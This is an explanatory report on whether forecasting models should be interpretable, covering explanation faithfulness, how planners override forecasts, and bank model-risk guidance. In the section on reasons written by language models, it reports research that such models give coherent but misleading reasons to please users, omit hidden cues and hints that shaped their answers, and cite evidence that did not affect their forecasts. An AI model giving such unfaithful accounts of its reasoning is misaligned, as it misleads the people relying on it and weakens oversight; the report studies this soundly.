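Many business predictions are based on a table of past cases, such as loans or car designs, instead of a sales history. Researchers at the business school INSEAD and the University of Antwerp compared interpretable and black-box models on nearly 100 such data sets, on subjects including pricing, bankruptcy and purchasing. The interpretable models were small decision trees, short lists of rules or simple linear formulas, and the black boxes included forests of hundreds of trees. According to INSEAD Knowledge's *Must AI Accuracy Come at the Cost of Comprehensibility?* (2023), an interpretable model was as accurate as a black box on almost 70% of the data sets. The researchers recommend fitting a simple model first and using a complex one only if it does clearly better.

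All these models predicted a category, such as whether a firm will go bankrupt, which makes ties more likely. A model that predicts "over target" for a car is right whether the car costs €10 or €1,000 too much. Two models can therefore be equally good at predicting categories while their errors in euros differ a good deal. The carmaker's regression nearly matched boosted trees within one generation of cars but was three percentage points behind on the next.

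Large projects and new products usually have few comparable past cases, so a test like M5 is impossible. An accuracy difference measured on thousands of grocery products is a poor guide to the error on one tunnel. The simulated series suggest that complicated methods of any kind do badly on short records. With 24 monthly observations, the automatic smoothing software did not find the seasonal pattern even in data generated by a seasonal smoothing formula, and its error was 2.7 times the error from repeating last year's values.

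### When a better forecast leads to the same order

The M5 organisers argued that small gains in accuracy can lead to considerable reductions in stock. Kolassa disagrees, at least for supermarkets. He says the studies the organisers cite, on subjects such as a pharmaceutical company's monthly sales and aircraft spare parts, do not apply to a shop that orders for its shelves every day.

His main reason is that shops order in packs, so they face the same rounding as a retailer that orders in pallets. If a product comes in packs of eight and the shop has none left, it orders one pack whether the forecast is four units or six.

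Of 929 products Kolassa looked at from a European retailer, shops could order only 168 (18%) in single units. Another 381 came in cartons of 12, and the largest packs held 100. He also calculated how much stock shops would need to cover demand on 97.5% of days for the products in the Walmart data. Depending on the method, this was six units or fewer for 73% to 90% of the forecasts, which is less than many packs hold.

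Two forecasts lead to different orders only when the stock on hand lies between them. Suppose the shop orders a carton of 12 whenever its stock is below the forecast, and its stock is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 11. Forecasts of five and six then lead to different decisions only when exactly five units are left, which happens one time in twelve. Even then, with the lower forecast, the shop will probably order the same carton a day or two later.

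Simple methods also did well on the forecast a shop needs for ordering, a high estimate that demand will rarely exceed. Kolassa took such estimates directly from each product's sales history, without a model. For individual products in individual stores, these estimates were competitive with the top 50 entries in a parallel contest that scored ranges instead of single numbers.

Forecast accuracy matters more during promotions, when a shop may sell many cartons in a few days and has to choose between ordering ten and ordering fifteen. Ordering too few leaves customers without the advertised product, and ordering too many can fill the shelves for weeks. Kolassa expects complex models to beat exponential smoothing more clearly on data with many promotions, so a retailer that depends on promotions has the most to lose by insisting on a simple formula.

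## Whether the explanations are true to the model

A retailer that depends on promotions may have good reason to forecast with a black-box model, and it will then need post-hoc explanations for anyone who questions the forecasts. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model computed. An unfaithful one can do harm even when the forecast is accurate, because a buyer who attributes a high forecast to a holiday will plan differently from one who attributes it to a promotion.

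Pérez-Cruz and colleagues point out that there is no universally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct, and that a misleading one can look plausible. Researchers can still identify particular ways explanations go wrong and measure how often each occurs.

### When two inputs carry the same information

Suppose a sales model has two inputs, last week's sales and average weekly sales over the last month, which have always moved together. One training run might produce a model that repeats last week's sales (the weekly model), and another might produce one that repeats the monthly average (the monthly model). Both inputs are usually 100 and are now 120, so both models forecast 120. Shapley values credit all 20 extra units to last week's sales in the weekly model and to the monthly average in the monthly model.

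Both explanations are faithful, but each describes only one of two equally good models. The models' forecasts differ once their inputs stop moving together. If the shop sells 120 a week for three weeks, then runs out of stock and sells 80, the weekly model forecasts 80 and the monthly model forecasts the four-week average, 110.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) prove in *The Attribution Impossibility* that when inputs are correlated and about equally useful, no ranking of them can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A faithful ranking matches the model, a stable one survives retraining, and a complete one places every input above or below every other. Retraining can produce two good models in which a pair of inputs rank in opposite orders. A ranking that stays the same must then contradict one of the models, unless it declares the two inputs tied and so gives up completeness.

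To see how common the problem is, they trained 20 boosted-tree models on each of 77 public data sets, changing only the random seed and the split of the data. In 68% of the data sets, at least one pair of correlated inputs swapped rank in more than 10% of comparisons between models. Among data sets with 20 or more inputs, the share was 93%. In a separate test of 50 models on simulated time series, the least stable pair was a raw series and its five-period moving average, both of which many sales models include. Any two of the models ranked that pair in opposite orders about half the time.

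Correlation alone does not change the order of inputs in an explanation. In data from Lending Club, an American lender, borrowers' age and the length of their credit history were closely correlated, but age contributed three times as much, so their order never changed.

Retraining on the same data without random sampling produces the same model every time, but forecasting teams refit their models as new data arrives. Caraker and colleagues simulated this by adding a little noise to the data at each retraining. The rank correlation with the original ordering of drivers fell from 1 to 0.65 after ten rounds and to 0.18 after 31, then recovered somewhat. A report that names a different "main driver" each quarter may therefore reflect the refitting rather than a change in the market.

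Methods that remove one input at a time make a different mistake, which is to undervalue inputs that overlap. *TempShap* planted two nearly identical inputs in artificial data. Removing either one did little damage because the model could still use the other, so the one-at-a-time method credited the pair with only about half of their joint value, while Shapley values credited them with roughly all of it.

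### Histories that could never happen

Suppose a model's inputs are the sales in each of the last four weeks and their average, and all five figures are 120. To measure the effect of last week's sales, a program changes that figure to 40 and leaves the others alone. The average should now be 100, but the altered record still has 120. Real sales can't produce such a record, so the training data contained nothing like it, and the model's output depends on how it happens to extrapolate.

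Oublal, Bouniot and colleagues (2026), in *TimeSAE*, raise this objection to several methods that hide parts of a time series, and propose a fix. They train one network to describe a history as a combination of a few learned patterns, which they call concepts, and another to rebuild the history from those concepts. To test whether a concept matters, they switch it off, rebuild the history and run the black-box model on the result. All the values change together, so the rebuilt history should look more like real data than one with parts hidden. During training, they also penalise differences between the black-box model's forecasts for the original and rebuilt histories.

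*TimeSAE* removes whatever each explanation method marked as relevant and scores the method by how far the model's output moves. On one set of electricity data, its own method scored 2.12, against 1.90 for the best rival and 1.00 for integrated gradients, a popular older method. It kept most of this lead when trained on one set of electricity data and applied to another. A rival did slightly better in two of the five main comparisons, on heart recordings and on athletes' movements.

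A method can score higher by removing more of the history, and the score does not test whether the unmarked parts were unimportant. *TimeSAE* is also itself a trained model that somebody has to check.

The values that testers substitute for deleted inputs can decide which explanation method wins. *TempShap* found that its Shapley rankings beat their rivals when averages replaced the deleted values, but not when the replacements fitted the rest of the history.

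### Different methods, different answers

In the earlier example, a promotion and a holiday together raise the forecast from 100 units to 190.

| Method | Promotion | Holiday | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add each input alone to an ordinary week | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| Shapley values | 50 | 40 | 90 |
| Remove each input alone from the actual week | 70 | 60 | 130 |

All three calculations are correct, but they answer different questions. A chart labelled "importance" seldom tells the manager which question it answers.

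Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, interviewed 25 data scientists at American technology and finance companies. Twenty-two almost always used several explanation methods on the same prediction, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One had seen bankruptcy count towards a loan denial in one explanation and against it in another. The researchers then showed pairs of conflicting explanations to 24 data scientists. In 86% of the responses, people either relied on an arbitrary rule, such as a favourite method, or did not know how to choose.

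SHAP can also give different explanations of the same model, because its results depend on which records it samples. Caraker and colleagues ran the general-purpose version 20 times on one fixed neural network, with a new sample of 50 records each time, and 11% of the pairs of inputs had an unstable order. With 200 records, this fell to 4%. When they retrained the network instead, 87% of the pairs were unstable. A larger sample is therefore an easy improvement, but it doesn't address the greater instability that comes from retraining.

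### What an attribution leaves open

Suppose two models forecast sales from price alone.

| Price | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| €12 (reference) | 100 | 100 |
| €10 (current) | 130 | 130 |
| €9 | 145 | 115 |

The Shapley value of the price is 130 − 100 = 30 in both models. A manager who sees that the lower price adds 30 units might expect another cut to add more. Model A would forecast an increase, but model B would forecast a decrease, perhaps because the firm has charged €9 only to clear old stock. The attribution is exact for both models but doesn't distinguish between them.

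Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that attributions can be an unreliable guide to how a model responds to changes in its inputs. Their theorem covers methods, such as Shapley values and integrated gradients, whose contributions add up to the difference between the forecast and a reference forecast, and which treat inputs separately when the model does. If the type of model is flexible enough, as neural networks are, any attribution for an input is compatible with any behaviour of the model near that input's current value. A user who has only the attribution therefore cannot be sure of doing better than guessing whether raising the input would raise the forecast. An attribution of zero also does not prove that the model ignores the input.

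The problem the theorem describes might be less severe in real models. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten neural networks on each of eight standard data sets. They tested whether attributions showed if the output was sensitive to an input, and which direction of change would raise the output. Shapley values and integrated gradients performed about as well as guessing in almost every test. On tabular data, simpler methods that examine small changes around the current value sometimes did much better, but nobody could have predicted when.

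Linear models are an exception, because all of these methods recover their behaviour exactly. This counts in favour of regression, although its users can read the coefficients without them.

For a black-box model, the researchers recommend running it repeatedly with different inputs. An analyst who wants the forecast at €9 can enter €9. This takes a lot of computation when many inputs change together. In their example with ten inputs, it takes about 20,000 runs to have a better than 90% chance of detecting that the model is sensitive to them.

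### Faithful to the model, wrong about the business

Entering a price of €9 into the model shows what it would forecast, which may differ from what customers would do. Suppose a shop charges €10 and sells 100 units in a normal week. It cuts the price to €8 only in weeks when demand is weak and it would otherwise sell 60. The cut adds 15 sales, so the shop sells 75. A model given only the price learns to forecast 75 units at €8, and a faithful explanation attributes −25 units to the discount. A manager who takes this as the discount's effect might cancel it and lose 15 sales in each of those weeks.

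As with the tow bar, the forecasts can stay accurate, and a better explanation method would not reveal the problem. To learn the effect of a discount, the shop would have to vary prices for reasons unrelated to demand, for example by choosing the weeks or branches for discounts at random.

Attributions to past sales are also easy to misread. *ML-IAM v1.0* (2026) describes machine-learning models that imitate the large simulations behind climate-policy scenarios. One of them uses its previous outputs as inputs, and the paper notes that a large attribution to such an input reflects the model's design, not an outside driver. The same applies to a sales forecast that relies mostly on last month's sales. The explanation is true to the model, but it doesn't show the sales director why customers are buying.

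### Forecasting models with built-in explanations

Some neural networks for forecasting explain their own forecasts, for example by showing weights on each input or a contribution from each stretch of the past. In *Information Bottleneck Learning for Faithful Time Series Forecasting Explanations*, Zheng, Cheng and colleagues (2026) tested such explanations and found that they are often not faithful to the model, although people tend to assume they are because they come from inside it.

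One test of whether an explanation is true to the model has two parts. Suppose a model forecasts 150 from the full history and 100 from the usual level and season alone, so the recent history adds 50. The explanation picks out three past weeks. The tester first replaces those weeks with their normal seasonal values, and the forecast drops to 105, a loss of 45 of the 50 units, or 0.9. The tester then keeps only those weeks and replaces everything else, and the forecast is 145, a loss of 5 of the 50 units, or 0.1. The score is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. A negative score means that the forecast changes more when only the chosen weeks are kept than when they are replaced.

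Zheng and colleagues also built a model, IB-Forecast. It first subtracts the average level and a learned seasonal pattern from the history and divides the remainder into blocks. A small network then selects some of the blocks, and a second network makes a forecast from those blocks alone. Finally, the model adds the average level and seasonal pattern back. The user limits how many blocks the first network can select. In the main tests, it selected between 14% and 20% of them.

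| Forecasting model | Hourly electricity data | 15-minute electricity data | Weather data |
|---|---|---|---|
| IB-Forecast | 0.95 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| DLinear, a linear model | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.84 |
| PatchDecomp | −0.21 | −0.17 | 0.41 |
| Temporal Fusion Transformer | −1.48 | −0.35 | 0.42 |

IB-Forecast was almost as accurate as the best black-box model. Its squared error averaged 0.344 over five data sets, against 0.343 for that model and 0.407 for DLinear. None of the tests used sales data.

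The test favours models that rely on a few observations. DLinear's explanation is exact because it comes straight from the model's weights, but the model spreads its reliance over the whole history. A twelve-month moving average would also score low. If every month were above normal by the same amount, deleting two months would remove a sixth of the effect, and keeping only those two would lose five-sixths, for a score of about −0.67. A low score therefore does not always mean the explanation is false.

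The claim that IB-Forecast needs only 14% to 20% of the observations also needs qualifying, because the model calculates the average level from the entire history and the network that chooses the blocks takes all of them as input. A closed block can therefore still affect the forecast indirectly. The explanation shows which blocks the final step used, but not how that step turned them into a number, because a neural network does the conversion.

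### Reasons written by language models

A language model can give a written reason for its forecast, but that reason may have little to do with how it reached the number. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that a language model has no access to the internal process that produces its answers and may offer a coherent but misleading reason to please the user. Earlier experiments support this concern. As *Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) recounts, Turpin and colleagues found that models often relied on hidden cues and left them out of their reasoning. Chen and colleagues later found that newer reasoning models seldom mentioned hints that had clearly influenced their answers.

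The closest evidence on forecasts comes from medicine. For each of 250 clinical-trial plans, *SAE-Audit* (2026) asked language models to predict whether the trial would be completed and to quote up to five passages as evidence. It then deleted those passages and asked again. One model, deepseek-v4-flash, gave exactly the same probability as before for 37% of the plans. Some of the deleted passages may still have influenced the first forecast, because a long document can make the same point twice. Still, a reader who checked the quotations would often have been checking text whose removal did not change the forecast.

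In *Why Large Language Models Fail at Tabular Prediction* (2026), researchers gave a language model 20 small prediction tasks with two inputs each and asked it to state the rule it had used. In ten tasks, its predictions largely fitted the data. In four of those ten, the rule it stated sounded plausible but did not fit the data. A finance team that checked only forecast accuracy would have accepted those four rules.

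Some evidence is more favorable to the explanations. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) counts an explanation as faithful if it helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions, and reports that language models' explanations do help. An explanation can pass this test and still omit something important, so this result is compatible with the less favorable ones. For example, a planner might learn from a rationale that the model generally raises its forecasts before holidays, but not that a stray figure in the prompt changed this particular forecast.

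Another approach is to measure the model's internal activity and ignore its written reasons. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) does this for a small language model trained to forecast, using simple classifiers to estimate how likely each forecast is to be right. This could help a firm decide which forecasts to trust, but it would not explain why the model made them.

### Checks before relying on an explanation

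An analyst who can retrain the model should start with the correlated inputs. Caraker and colleagues suggest grouping inputs with a correlation above 0.5, training five models with different seeds, and comparing the credit each input in a group gets in each model. Suppose last week's sales get 12, −8, 15, −5 and 6 units more credit than the monthly average in the five models. The mean difference is 4 and its standard error is about 4.5, so the ratio is 0.9, below the 1.96 they require before ranking one input above the other. The analyst should then report the two inputs' combined credit as a single total for "recent sales".

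They also suggest averaging the Shapley values over 25 or more models. This makes the ranking of inputs much steadier, although one pair of inputs in Taiwanese credit-card data still changed places 16% of the time. The averaged values no longer describe any single model, but if a firm uses the average of the models' forecasts as its own, they explain that forecast exactly, provided every model uses the same reference.

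The second check is to delete the inputs that the explanation names, then keep only those inputs, and measure how far the forecast moves each time. The analyst should fill the gaps with realistic values, such as the seasonal norm, and compare the results with those from deleting the same number of inputs at random. This check only requires running the model, so it also works when a supplier keeps the model's workings secret.

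To test a language model's explanation, the analyst can remove the cited evidence from the prompt and ask again. Because the answers vary from run to run, the analyst needs several runs with the evidence and several without it to tell a real effect from chance.

These checks would support some of the sentences that people write in budget reports, but not others.

| Sentence in the report | What would support it |
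|---|---|
| "Recent sales add 20 units to the forecast." | An attribution to the whole group of recent-sales inputs, with the reference stated |
| "Last week's sales matter more than the monthly average." | The same order in nearly all retrained models |
| "The model forecasts 115 units at a price of €9." | Running the model at €9 |
| "We would sell 115 units at a price of €9." | A price trial or similar evidence; no explanation of the model is enough |
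| "The language model forecast 190 because of the holiday." | Repeated runs with and without the holiday; the written reason is not enough |

Published scores for explanation methods are usually averages over hundreds or thousands of forecasts, and a method with a good average can still explain one of them wrongly. Before a firm commits a large sum based on a single forecast, the analyst should run the checks on that forecast.

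## Whether explanations help people use forecasts and catch errors

An explanation can accurately describe how a model made its forecast and still leave people's decisions unchanged or make them worse. Researchers test this by comparing people who get an explanation with people who don't, but they measure three different effects. Acceptance is how closely people follow the forecast, accuracy is how close their final figure is to the actual one, and detection is whether they notice a forecast that is badly wrong.

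Suppose a model's forecasts are off by 10 units for nine products out of ten and by 100 for the tenth, while a buyer forecasting alone is off by 25 for every product. If the buyer accepts every model forecast, the average error is 19 units. If the buyer accepts the nine good forecasts and replaces the bad one, it is 11.5. An explanation that only makes the model more convincing could therefore reduce the buyer's average error from 25 to 19 while making the bad forecast harder to catch.

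### What planners do to forecasts

Most companies let staff override a model's forecast. Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, studied more than 60,000 forecasts at four companies based in Britain: a national retailer, a food company, a drug company and a maker of cleaning products. They also interviewed the forecasters, who were all professionals doing their normal jobs, and sat in on review meetings.

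Staff changed about 75% of the forecasts. This cannot be a simple average of the four companies, because the retailer's staff changed only 8%. Its four forecasters had over 26,000 forecasts to make each week. The drug company held 17 review meetings a month, which took about 80 hours of managers' time.

At the three manufacturers, overrides reduced the average percentage error by 3.6 points. Large changes helped most, probably because planners who make them risk criticism from senior managers and so need solid information. Small changes made little difference and sometimes did harm. Upward changes did much worse than downward ones, and more than a third of them went in the wrong direction. For example, if a planner raises a forecast from 600 units to 650 and the company sells 580, the error grows from 20 units to 70.

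Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism for most of these mistakes. They calculate that if the manufacturers had banned upward changes, overrides would have improved accuracy by more than 20 points instead of 3.6. They consider a ban unrealistic because some upward changes reflect real news. Instead, they recommend that staff record a reason for each change, which none of the four companies did effectively.

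The retailer's upward changes looked far worse, raising the average error from 32% to 65%. But its forecasters were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, an amount higher than expected sales. They called both figures "forecasts", so another manager could easily have mistaken one for the other.

Many of these planners had their own explanations for their changes. Fildes and Goodwin found that people could give a reason for almost any movement in a sales graph, including random ones, and that this made them overconfident. They cite a day in 2003 when the price of US government bonds rose and then fell within half an hour, and a news channel attributed both movements to the capture of Saddam Hussein. A planner with a list of the model's inputs may have more material for explanations like these.

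### Losing faith in a model after it errs

People also abandon good models. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments, three in a university laboratory with 921 people and two online with 1,446. In the first, 361 people predicted how well business students had done, using details from their applications. Some made 15 practice forecasts, some watched a statistical model make them, some did both, and a control group did neither. Each person then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine a cash bonus.

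The model was more accurate than the people in all five experiments. But participants who had seen it work, and so seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it, even if they had seen it outperform them. People lost confidence in the model faster than in a human forecaster who made the same mistake.

In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) asked 288 people, with an average age of 22, to predict 20 pupils' percentile ranks on a maths test. The researchers told them that a model's forecasts missed by 17.5 points on average. Some people could only accept or reject the model's forecasts, while others could make limited changes to them.

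| What participants could do with the model's forecasts | Share who chose the model | Average change, where they could make one |
|---|---|---|
| Use them as they were | 32% | none |
| Change each one by up to 10 points | 76% | 4.7 points |
| Change 10 of the 20 by any amount | 73% | 10.6 points |

Participants who could change the forecasts were also more accurate, because more of them used the model. In a later experiment, the size of the permitted change did not affect how many people chose the model. A little control more than doubled acceptance, although the researchers did not explain to any group how the model worked.

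A firm could copy this by capping overrides at, say, 5%, but a cap would block large overrides, which were the useful ones at the manufacturers Fildes and Goodwin studied. The firm might do better to allow small changes freely, though they do little to improve accuracy, and to require a written reason for large ones.

### A visible formula and a bad forecast

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) is the main test of whether a readable model helps people catch errors. In four experiments, 3,800 paid online participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a regression. The first experiment divided 1,250 people into five groups. Four groups had a model with either two or eight inputs, and saw either its formula with the coefficients or only its predictions. The fifth group had no model. The two-input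 and eight-input models gave the same predictions for all the typical apartments.

People who saw the two-input formula were best at guessing what the model would predict, but they did not follow its predictions more closely than people who saw an eight-input black box. The experiment was large enough to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of $50,000. On typical apartments, every group with a model was more accurate than the group without one, though people would have done better by copying the model's prediction.

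To test whether people would catch the model's errors, the researchers included two apartments with more bathrooms than bedrooms. The model added $350,000 for each bathroom, so it valued a one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms at $700,000 more than the same apartment with one. People who could see the $350,000 in the formula corrected this price less than people who could not. On the other odd apartment, which had actually been sold, people who saw the formula made larger errors than those who didn't, and people without a model made the smallest errors. The researchers found the same pattern when they repeated the experiment with 750 new people and prices a tenth as high.

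Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think that people overlooked the strange apartment because they were busy reading the formula. In their third experiment, people estimated each price before seeing the model, and those shown the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, a note pointed out that the apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. People did worst with the eight-input formula in the first two experiments, which suggests that a long regression may be worse for its users than either a short one or a black box.

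This weakens the claim that people who can read a model will catch its mistakes, but the volunteers were not cost controllers. The controller in the tow-bar example knows the product and has time to study the formula once instead of judging a dozen cases in a row. Still, a firm could easily use both remedies, and neither requires an interpretable model. Controllers can write down their own estimate before opening the model's, and software can flag a car with an unusual combination of features.

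### Planners at a fashion company

The closest test on planning staff took place at Tapestry, the American company that owns Coach and Kate Spade, where product allocators decide how many of each item to send to each store. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment there and 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made these decisions.

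For half of the decisions, the allocators received recommendations from a weighted moving average of the last three weeks' sales. For the other half, they received them from a machine-learning model that they could not follow, which used 16 weeks of sales as well as promotions and holidays. They accepted the machine-learning model's recommendations more often. *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, Brown's article from MIT's business school, reports that where the two models performed about equally well, overruling the moving average led to more empty shelves and lower revenue, but it does not give the size of these effects.

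The interviews suggest this happened because, when the moving average gave a surprising figure, allocators worked out a story about what had produced it and decided that they knew better. The researchers call this overconfident troubleshooting. Allocators couldn't do the same with the black box because they couldn't see how it produced its figures.

However, the allocators knew that respected colleagues had helped to develop and test the black-box model, and the researchers think this was partly why they accepted it. The experiment therefore cannot show how much of the difference came from interpretability alone. Planners might also override a moving average less often if they had helped to build it. Still, Tapestry's allocators had to act on the recommendations, whereas the carmaker's cost experts were only saying which models they would choose when most of them preferred less accurate ones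 that they could explain.

*Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (2022), which concerns choices such as which sales lead to pursue, reports a similar problem from another field experiment. The explanations in the experiment let people's existing beliefs influence how they judged the options, which made them too confident in some.

Explanations can also make people accept too much of what an AI recommends. *AI explanations may do more harm than good* (Wright, 2026) describes a study in which researchers from Harvard, MIT and the University of Washington asked 228 experienced evaluators to review proposals for innovations. Evaluators whose AI tool explained its reasoning tended to make worse decisions than those who got only a recommendation, because the explanations were persuasive and seem to have made them follow the AI too much. Accuracy also suffered at Tapestry, but there seeing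 how the model worked made people follow it too little.

Past cases may be a more useful kind of explanation because they include outcomes. *Comparables XAI* (2026) describes an experiment in which people estimated house prices, salaries or energy use with the help of similar examples. Some participants were valuation experts, and one called the task "very similar" to her daily work. One participant saw that the AI's estimates were too low for all the similar cases and raised the new estimate. A list of inputs would not have revealed that pattern. Another only checked that the adjustments went in a sensible direction and then followed the system's price. These comments show how people used the examples, but not whether their estimates improved.

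### Auditors and an AI's estimate

Auditors check whether a company's estimates, such as a bank's expected loan losses, are reasonable, and can propose that management change an estimate if other evidence contradicts it. In *Man Versus Machine*, Commerford, Dennis and colleagues (2022) gave auditors evidence that contradicted management's figure and varied only whether the evidence came from the audit firm's AI system or from a human specialist.

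Auditors who got the evidence from the AI proposed smaller changes, so the final figure stayed closer to management's. The effect was larger when management had used relatively objective inputs. This result shows how far auditors accepted the AI's evidence. Discounting that evidence would harm accuracy only if the AI was closer to the truth than management was. But companies usually know more about their own accounts than auditors do and often prefer a favourable figure, so an auditor who discounts contrary evidence gives up one of the few checks on that figure.

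The two results do not conflict, because the auditors compared an AI with a person while the allocators at Tapestry compared two algorithms. Later research by Commerford and Jenny Ulla of the University of Illinois found that the way a firm described an AI's ability to adapt affected how much people relied on its estimates (Gies College of Business, 2025). The college advises firms to be open about how uncertain the estimates are and who oversees them. Hammann and Wouters also cite a 2022 study by Chen and colleagues suggesting that people resist a computer's figure more when it is bad news for their goals. A product manager who hopes to launch a car may therefore question a high cost estimate more than a low one, however good the explanation is.

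### People who do not ask for an explanation

All these studies showed people the explanation automatically, but employees often have to open another screen to see it. Researchers in Canada asked 363 business students to set the nightly price of a rental property, then gave them advice from either an AI or a human. According to Smith School of Business' *Explaining Away AI Insights*, only half asked for an explanation, and participants were less likely to ask the AI than the human. Many of those who asked kept their original price.

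Following the advice would always have raised the students' expected income, but they were significantly less likely to accept it when it was to lower the price. For example, cutting the price from $160 to $130 raises a host's expected income from $80 to $91 if the chance of a booking rises from 50% to 70%. The students seem to have given more weight to the lower price than to the better odds, and an explanation full of probabilities did little to change that.

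Chan (2026), in *Preference for Explainable AI*, tested whether people deliberately avoid explanations. Online participants acted as loan officers for a private American lender, with an AI's predictions of which borrowers would default on real $10,000 loans. According to Altiorem's summary of the research, *Preference for explainable AI*, some participants received a fixed $0.50 bonus, while others received $1.00 only if the loan was repaid.

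*Explanations on Mute*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, found that about 80% of participants chose to see the prediction but only about 45% chose to see the explanation. Participants whose bonus depended on repayment were more eager to see the prediction and 8.8 percentage points more likely to avoid the explanation, which might have revealed that the AI marked borrowers down for their race or gender. This gap in avoidance almost vanished when Chan replaced the demographic details with arbitrary ones, and explanations that did reveal such a penalty led more people to override the AI's recommendation. Most of these participants' extra avoidance therefore came from not wanting to know whether the AI penalized borrowers this way.

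Sales forecasts rarely raise questions of race or gender, but a manager paid for hitting a budget may have similar reasons not to question a convenient forecast. If an explanation might show that next year's growth depends on a promotion nobody has approved, the manager has an incentive to accept the forecast without reading the explanation.

Chan's second experiment left out the moral issue. An AI labelled a loan "high risk", and participants said how much they would pay to learn whether a two-year gap in the borrower's employment was the reason. They then learned, for free, that the borrower had spent those two years earning a professional certificate. This should have made the explanation more valuable, because participants could now give the label less weight if it was based on the gap. Instead, the amount they would pay fell by 25.6%. When Chan guided participants through the reasoning,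 the amount rose by 23.7%.

The same logic applies to a buyer whose model forecasts 80 units instead of the usual 100, and who knows that the shop closed for repairs for part of last month. The buyer should raise the forecast if the model lowered it because of last month's sales, but not if the model lowered it because a rival has cut prices. The buyer needs an explanation to know which is true, so people with inside knowledge have the most to gain from one. Chan's result suggests that many of them will not realise this unless somebody shows them.

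### What a hundred experiments found

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments from 2020 to mid-2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. The participants included doctors, students and online workers. The table gives differences in performance as Hedges' *g*, which divides each difference by the typical variation in performance so that results from different tasks can be compared. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

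| Comparison | Effect (*g*) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | 0.53 to 0.74 |
| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.39 to −0.07 |
| The same, where the AI alone beat people alone | −0.54 | −0.71 to −0.37 |
| The same, where people alone beat the AI alone | +0.46 | 0.28 to 0.66 |

AI advice usually made people more accurate, but when the AI was more accurate than people working alone, they would have done better to accept its answer every time. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people alone 55%, and people with the AI 69%. In the same experiment with pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time alone and 90% with the AI's help. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

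Explaining the AI's answers made no significant difference. Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *The Effect of AI Explanations on Complementary Team Performance*, point out that earlier studies had found a benefit from explanations only where the AI alone outperformed both the person and the team. In those cases, explanations may have helped only by getting people to accept the AI's better answers, which a firm could also achieve by limiting overrides.

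The meta-analysis is a limited guide to forecasting because about 85% of its effects come from choices between fixed options, its results vary widely between experiments, and the AI systems it covers are now old. Newer systems are more likely to outperform people working alone, and adding a person did the most harm in those cases.

The experiments also gave people little chance to learn. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the same 74 papers and found that only ten had any groups that were told the right answer after each case. The typical experiment was a single session of 30 cases with no practice. In groups given explanations but no such feedback, people working with AI did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (*g* = −0.31). With both explanations and feedback, they tended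 to do better than either alone (*g* = +0.30), but the interval runs from −0.18 to 0.48 and the estimate comes from only 24 of the 370 effects. None of the experiments assigned feedback at random, so something else about those studies could account for the difference.

If feedback makes explanations useful, a retailer's buyers have an advantage, because they see actual sales every week and can learn which explanations to believe. A carmaker's controllers may wait years to learn what a car really costs. They could instead practise on older cars by estimating each car's cost, looking at the model's figure and explanation, and then seeing the true cost. The German carmaker has cost records for more than 135,000 cars that its controllers could use, but practising on them would not have prepared the controllers for the new electronics that the model got wrong.

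## Whom the rules hold responsible, and how that steers the choice of model

Explanations and practice will not catch every bad forecast, so a firm must also decide who answers for the ones they miss. Many regulators and auditors start from the view that people and procedures are responsible, whether the figure came from a moving average or a neural network. The firm chooses the model, decides how far to rely on it and spends the money.

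After a bad forecast, an inquiry would then examine who approved the model for this purpose, whether anyone outside the team that built it had tested it, and whether anyone acted when the errors began to grow. A firm can have good answers to these questions for a model that nobody can interpret, yet have none for a regression with five inputs if the analyst who chose them left without writing down why.

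The weakness of this view is that the same procedures are harder to carry out on some models than on others. Regulators usually want the closest checks on the riskiest models, and they count complexity as a risk. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues find this somewhat ironic, because explainability then matters most for the models that lack it. A rule that formally treats all models alike can therefore still lead a firm to choose the simplest one.

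### The American guidance for banks

From 2011, American bank supervisors used a letter called SR 11-7, which described how a bank should approve, test and document its models. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other agencies replaced it with SR 26-2, *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management*. They expect the new guidance to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, although a smaller bank with many complex models may need it too.

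The agencies define a model as a complex quantitative method that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates. This definition excludes simple arithmetic, such as spreadsheet calculations, and software that follows fixed rules. The agencies also exclude generative AI, such as chatbots, and agentic AI, which carries out tasks with little supervision, because both are new and changing quickly. A bank has to set its own controls for these.

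The guidance therefore covers a large bank that forecasts loan losses with boosted trees, but probably not one that asks a chatbot for the same forecast or adjusts last year's figure in a spreadsheet. It is less clear whether the guidance covers time-series foundation models, because the agencies do not define generative AI. Some of these models, including the original Chronos, forecast by randomly sampling possible futures, much as a language model samples words.

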